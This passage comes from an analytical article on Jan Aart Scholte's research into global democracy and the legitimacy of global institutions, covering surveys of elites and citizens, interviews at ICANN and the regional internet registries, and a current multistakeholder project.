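He sorted existing proposals into six groups and found that nearly all of them stayed within liberal assumptions. Communitarians think democracy can work only inside nation-states and want to roll globalization back. Multilateralists rely on cooperation among democratic states, while world federalists would create a world parliament and world citizenship. Supporters of stakeholder democracy favour multistakeholder organisations such as ICANN. A fifth group puts its hopes in public deliberation, and a sixth in resistance by social movements. Scholte complained that these movements often wanted liberal democracy to work better and, when they proposed something else, rarely explained how it would operate.

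He blamed this narrowness partly on the fact that most of the research came from political theorists in North America and Western Europe who had little contact with other cultures or with people outside universities. He proposed a method based on diversity among participants, reflexivity (researchers examining their own position) and praxis (joining research to practical action). Drawing on Building Global Democracy, he argued that this method could produce different ideas of who "the people" are, make room for non-modern institutions, deepen justice and confront entrenched hierarchies of power.

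This was less of a break than the title suggests. Scholte had already told Aurora in 2004 that he had severe doubts about liberal democracy on a world scale, and in 2019 he still thought that representative assemblies, human rights and civil society could be useful. But he had earlier treated civil society as the main route to accountability, and now he listed it among the parts of the liberal model that might not be enough.

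The new position is more open to people whom the old one left out, but it is harder to test. It is much easier to check whether the IMF has published a document or compensated someone than whether a new idea of "the people" has made global governance more democratic. Theresa Squatrito, writing for E-International Relations about Scholte's earlier version of the argument, found his principles desirable but under-specified, because he had not explained how to balance them against one another. His own complaint about the social movements was similar. He acknowledged that post-liberal democracy would be difficult to put into practice, and for now the four parts of accountability are easier to use.

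### Digital technology and AI

Scholte has also applied the idea of polycentric governing to digital technology. In *Global Digital Data Governance*, Aguerre, Campbell-Verduyn and Scholte (2024) argue that access to digital data is highly unequal and that much data governance lacks adequate democratic accountability. They mention artificial intelligence (AI) as part of the wider change, but Janet Hui Xue wrote the book's chapter on governing AI.

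He has said little publicly about AI. Leiden University's *SAILS x GTGC* lists him as one of four panellists at a lunch seminar on AI and governance, which his programme hosted with the university's AI programme, SAILS. A report of the 2024 discussion paraphrases him as saying that AI governance is polycentric, and that having many rule-makers makes coordination hard but brings in more expertise and widens democratic participation. His research on civil society suggests caution about participation, since the people who use such openings tend to be those who already have influence.

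In 2026 he wrote the closing essay for a special issue of *Information, Communication & Society* on digital governance. AoIR's *New Special Issue*, an announcement to internet researchers, gives its theme as the effect of polycentricity on trust and legitimacy. The other articles cover AI legislation in the European Union, Canada and the United States, as well as police surveillance and blockchains. Scholte does not appear to have published a view on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on catastrophic risks from AI.

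## Why do people accept or reject the authority of global institutions?

In his work on accountability, Scholte asked how global institutions could answer to the people they affect. From 2016 he also studied why those people accept or reject the institutions' authority. This matters because most global institutions have few means of forcing anyone to obey, so they need people to cooperate willingly. In *Sources of Legitimacy in Global Governance*, Scholte (2019) points out, for example, that the United Nations Secretariat has fewer staff than the New York Fire Department and a smaller budget than the city of Stockholm.

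Scholte pursued the question mainly through the Legitimacy in Global Governance (LegGov) programme, which he convened with Jonas Tallberg and Karin Bäckstrand. According to the programme page of its funder, Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, LegGov brought together sixteen researchers from three Swedish universities. The three conveners edited its first book, *Legitimacy in Global Governance: Sources, Processes, and Consequences* (2018), which sets out to explain how global institutions gain, keep and lose legitimacy.

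They define legitimacy as the belief that an institution has a right to rule and uses it appropriately. This belief goes deeper than liking a leader or a policy. Someone can dislike the head of the IMF and disagree with its advice on public spending, yet still accept its authority. Scholte thinks influential elites have treated the IMF in much this way, since they kept backing it after what most observers saw as its poor handling of several financial crises.

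Whether an institution deserves this belief is a separate question. Scholte's starkest example is the Nuremberg rallies of the 1930s, where the crowds plainly regarded the Nazi state as legitimate, though no moral philosophy could justify that state. In a less extreme case, a survey might find that most people affected by the World Bank trust it, and a philosopher could still argue that it fails basic standards of justice.

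### Sources, processes and consequences

The sources of legitimacy are the reasons people consider an institution legitimate. Scholte groups the reasons that lie in the institution under purpose, procedure, performance and personality. People may trust the World Health Organization (WHO) because its purpose is to fight disease, whatever they think of its procedures or results. Many trusted the UN more while Kofi Annan led it. Other reasons lie in the person judging the institution, such as a sense of being a global citizen or a general readiness to trust others.

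Processes are what people do to build up or destroy an institution's legitimacy. In the 2018 book's chapter on these, *Legitimation and Delegitimation in Global Governance*, Bäckstrand and Fredrik Söderbaum divide them into discursive, institutional and behavioural practices. Officials use a discursive practice when they describe their decisions as technical expertise. Governments used an institutional one when they created the UN Human Rights Council, changing the institution to fit a widely held norm. The Occupy protesters of 2011 and 2012 used behavioural practices to attack the legitimacy of global economic bodies.

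In theory, one consequence of legitimacy is that a trusted institution finds it easier to raise money, reach decisions and get others to follow its rules. In *Global legitimacy crises* (2022), Thomas Sommerer and three LegGov colleagues used media reports to look for crises at 32 international organisations between 1985 and 2020, and found them at some but not others. They then studied the WTO and the UN climate convention closely and found that crises had positive as well as negative effects. An institution may therefore benefit from losing support, which complicates the view that more legitimacy always helps.

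### Scholte's case for social structure

Scholte's own chapter in the 2018 book, on social structure, is where he departs furthest from most of his field. He argues that institutional design and individual attitudes, which researchers usually use to explain legitimacy, both depend on the surrounding society. People approve of a transparent organisation only if they already value transparency, and in many times and places nobody has expected it of rulers. He therefore asks where such norms come from. The possible sources he considers include modern rationalism, capitalism, the dominance of a powerful state, the prevailing ways of talking about a subject, and entrenched inequalities of class, race and gender.

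Scholte thinks these structures are just part of the explanation. They last only as long as people and organisations keep reproducing them, so he wants researchers to study institutions, individuals and structures together.

Scholte took the argument further in "Beyond institutionalism" (2021), a commentary on Michael Zürn's book *A Theory of Global Governance*. He praised the book but objected that scholars like Zürn look for the sources of legitimacy mainly in an organisation's mandate, operations and results. He gave the counterexample of ICANN, which observers generally regarded as participatory and effective, but whose legitimacy suffered for years because many people saw it as a tool of American power. He suggested that, because of their belief in capitalism, elites kept trusting global financial bodies even when those bodies worked poorly. Zürn agreed that deeper structures matter,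 but said he took capitalism and competing states as given in his theory.

The ICANN example is persuasive because good procedures alone should have earned it more trust. If American dominance was the problem, confidence in ICANN should have risen after the United States gave up its contract with the organization in 2016. That comparison is no longer possible because nobody had run a large survey of ICANN's legitimacy before then. The claim about capitalism is even harder to test, since there is no comparable global economy without it. Scholte wrote in 2019 that no empirical study had yet combined all three kinds of source. LegGov's largest survey project, which concentrated on individuals, did not combine them either.

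### The gap between elites and citizens

Scholte carried out that project with Tallberg, Lisa Dellmuth and Soetkin Verhaegen. They studied whether leaders and ordinary people see international organisations differently, as commentators on populism often assume. They published the results in 2022 in an article, "The elite–citizen gap in international organization legitimacy", and a book, *Citizens, Elites, and the Legitimacy of Global Governance*.

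The researchers took citizens' views from the World Values Survey, which interviewed nationally representative samples totaling 8,896 people in Brazil, Germany, the Philippines, Russia and the United States between 2017 and 2019. Over roughly the same period, they surveyed 599 people in the same countries who held leading positions in government, political parties, business, civil society, the media and research. No complete list of such people exists, so the researchers filled quotas for each group, and the elite sample is not representative.

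Citizens and elites rated their confidence in the UN, the IMF, the World Bank, the WTO, the WHO and the International Criminal Court on a scale from 0 (none at all) to 3 (a great deal). Citizens averaged 1.4 and elites 1.8. The gap was widest for the UN, at 0.6, and narrowest for the WTO, at 0.3. Among elites, government officials differed most from citizens, and civil society leaders differed least. In the Philippines the gap was slightly reversed, because citizens there trusted the economic organisations more than elites did.

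Elites also had more confidence than citizens in their own national governments, again by 0.4. Much of the gap may therefore have little to do with globalization, because people who run things may trust institutions in general more than other people do.

To explain the gap, the researchers paired every elite respondent with every citizen from the same country. If a Brazilian newspaper editor gave all six organisations a 2 and a Brazilian bus driver gave them all a 1, the gap for that pair would be 1. The researchers then checked whether pairs with a larger gap in confidence also differed more in social and economic position, political values, attachment to the world or the nation, and trust in domestic institutions.

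Confidence in the national government was the factor most consistently linked to confidence in international organisations. In every country except the United States, paired elites and citizens who differed more in the first also differed more in the second. Education and satisfaction with household finances mattered most in the United States, and more for the economic organisations than for the others. Political values followed the expected pattern mainly in the United States, where people on the left have more confidence in international organisations. In Brazil, Germany and the Philippines, elites who were to the right of the citizens they were paired with had more confidence in the economic organisations.

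The four researchers concluded that all four explanations had support, but their own averages give reason to doubt that elites have more confidence in the UN because they feel closer to the world. The researchers had expected elites to feel closer to the world than citizens do, but elites scored 1.1 and citizens 1.4. Feeling close to the world may well go with confidence in the UN, but it can't explain why elites have more confidence if they feel less close. The link also disappeared from the combined results when the researchers left out attachment to the nation. Liberal values on matters such as immigration and abortion have a similar problem, because the elite respondent was more liberal than the citizen in about 22% of pairs and more traditional in about 26%.

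Another result casts some doubt on Scholte's proposal, in his Leiden lecture, to build legitimacy through public education. About 62% of elites answered three factual questions about global governance correctly, against 20% of citizens, but this gap in knowledge hardly ever predicted the gap in confidence. Three questions are a crude measure, but the result gives little reason to expect that people who learn more about the IMF will trust it more. In comments to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Dellmuth proposed a somewhat different remedy, a continued dialogue about what each country contributes to the international order.

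None of these links establishes a cause. People may judge the UN by their own government because they know their government better, or a general habit of trusting may explain their trust in both. Experiments can separate such possibilities more cleanly. Dellmuth and Tallberg (2022) ran one with representative samples of Germans and Americans, varying the authority and purpose of the organisations they described. If researchers assign the descriptions at random, they can attribute differences in the answers to the descriptions. But a reaction to a short description may not resemble a belief someone has held for years.

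### Inside ICANN

The six organisations in the LegGov survey all belong to governments. Scholte studied one that does not, ICANN, with Hortense Jongen, a political scientist at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam. For *Legitimacy in Multistakeholder Global Governance at ICANN* (2021), Jongen and Scholte interviewed 529 people involved in governing the internet in 2018 and 2019. They reached all 30 people who had served on ICANN's board since 2015, 132 members of staff and 305 participants from the "community" that develops its policies. The other 62 worked on internet governance but took no part in ICANN. For the views of people further removed from ICANN, they used a LegGov survey of 860 political and social leaders from the same five countries, plus South Africa and international bodies.

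Interviewees rated their confidence in "the current workings of ICANN overall" from 0 (very low) to 4 (very high). This wording doesn't fully match the definition of legitimacy, because someone who thinks ICANN has the right to run the domain name system might still give it a low score if they think it is currently performing badly.

Jongen and Scholte found strong confidence in ICANN among its board and staff, and moderate to high confidence in its community. Confidence declined further from the centre, as they had expected, and about half of the 860 leaders had no opinion of ICANN. Average confidence was much the same across social groups and world regions, although Jongen and Scholte had expected less among women, younger people, people of colour and those who don't speak English as a first language, because these groups are minorities at ICANN.

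Jongen and Scholte left the general public out of their study because so few people have heard of ICANN. That was sensible, but it means the results exclude the billions of people who depend on its work. The public's unfamiliarity with ICANN also challenges the idea that global institutions need legitimacy, because ICANN has coordinated the internet's names for more than two decades while most users had no opinion about its right to do so. ICANN may need the confidence only of the engineers, companies and officials who could refuse to cooperate or move its work elsewhere.

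Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, then used the interviews to ask whether people who see ICANN as unequal trust it less, and found no relationship. Participants generally gave more weight to other aspects of ICANN's purpose, procedure and performance. Jongen and Scholte concluded that policy elites at ICANN may favour equality in principle but are unlikely to put it first in practice.

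This counts against one part of Scholte's structural argument, since he had suggested that people would withhold legitimacy from bodies that seemed to embody unfair hierarchies. One defence is that the people most put off by inequality at ICANN may have left or never joined, and so be missing from the sample. Interviews with people who dropped out could check this. Another is that participants may be so used to inequality that they no longer hold it against the organisation. This is harder to accept, because the theory could then explain both a strong relationship between perceived inequality and legitimacy and the absence of one.

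In a third article, *Institutional sources of legitimacy in multistakeholder global governance at ICANN*, Jongen and Scholte (2024) directly examined how perceptions of purpose, procedure and performance affect confidence in ICANN. Cause is again difficult to establish. Procedures that seem fair may lead participants to trust ICANN, or participants may call the procedures fair because they already trust it.

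Scholte already had some connection to ICANN through his earlier advisory work. He and Jongen also presented their findings to the board in Brussels in April 2023, according to Leiden University's *ICANN presentation*. These connections probably helped them interview every board member, but do not seem to have made their account flattering, since the 2021 article calls the legitimacy of multistakeholder governance "somewhat tenuous".

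### Three registries with the same design

Five regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that let devices find one another on the internet. Three of them serve mainly the global South: AFRINIC in Africa, APNIC in Asia and the Pacific, and LACNIC in Latin America and the Caribbean. Members elect the boards, and governments have no formal role in decisions. For *Empowering the Global South* (2026), Jongen, Scholte and colleagues interviewed 391 of the registries' board members, staff, member organisations and other participants between 2022 and 2024.

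Average confidence in LACNIC and APNIC was among the highest for any internet governance institution. Many views of AFRINIC were strongly positive, and many were deeply negative. Participants in all three nevertheless supported the principle that organisations led from the South and independent of governments should do this work.

The comparison is useful because the three registries have so much in common. If Southern leadership or independence from governments were enough to win people's trust, AFRINIC should have done as well as the others. Jongen and colleagues attribute its mixed results to operational problems. This favours the institutional explanation, that people trust organisations that work, over the structural one that Scholte prefers. However, there are only three cases, and the regions also differ in wealth and politics. The study also shares the main limitation of the ICANN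 research, because it covers participants in the registries but not ordinary internet users.

### When belief is misplaced

Critics of this kind of research worry that it overlooks domination. Brassett and Tsingou, two scholars of international political economy, report a view common among critical and neo-Marxist writers that "one man's legitimacy is another man's domination". If people trust an institution that exploits them, a high confidence score measures how well the exploitation works. A researcher who advises the institution on raising its score may make things worse.

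Scholte and his colleagues accept that belief can be misplaced. The 2018 book includes a chapter by Hans Agné on how normative or sociological this research should be. Scholte replies that the two kinds of study need each other. Surveys can show philosophers whether anyone shares their standards, and philosophy can help decide whether an institution's popularity is a good thing. In "Beyond institutionalism" he partly agreed with the critics, warning that researchers who avoid questions of value can end up supporting the existing order without noticing.

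The reply justifies measuring beliefs, but it is a weaker defence of some of Scholte's own recommendations. His 2019 article discusses how global governance "might acquire greater legitimacy", and he dismissed the danger of too much legitimacy as "distantly hypothetical". That is reasonable if the problem is a weak UN that can't act on climate change. It is less reassuring about the IMF, which he had found poorly accountable and which, by his own account, influential elites continued to trust after its failures. Such an institution should become more trustworthy before anyone tries to increase trust in it.

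### The multistakeholder project, 2025 to 2028

Scholte's current project examines how well global institutions perform as well as what people believe about them. According to Leiden University's *NWO grant for research on new type of global organisation*, the Dutch Research Council has given him €813,000 over four years to compare the capacity, effectiveness and legitimacy of ICANN, the Global Fund and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for sustainable logging. Jongen and two doctoral students, Laura Birbalaite and Sarah Anne Stevens, are working on the project with him. They could find out whether people trust the organisations that get results.

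The earlier studies could not settle this because they measured people's opinions of an organisation's performance, not the performance itself. If the Global Fund saves many lives but attracts little confidence, while ICANN attracts a lot of confidence with a weaker record, that would support Scholte's view that legitimacy depends on more than how well an institution works. If confidence and results go together in all three organisations, the simpler explanation, that people trust institutions that work well, will be more plausible.

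The comparison will be difficult because deaths prevented, forests protected and domain names kept running have no common scale. Three organisations are also too few to separate the effect of results from everything else that differs between them. The team could learn most by interviewing people outside the organisations, such as patients in countries that receive grants and villagers living beside certified forests. The participants from outside the team at its first advisory board meeting, in May 2025, were two academics and staff from ICANN and the Forest Stewardship Council, according to Leiden University's *Multistakeholder Global Governance Advisory Board Meeting*.
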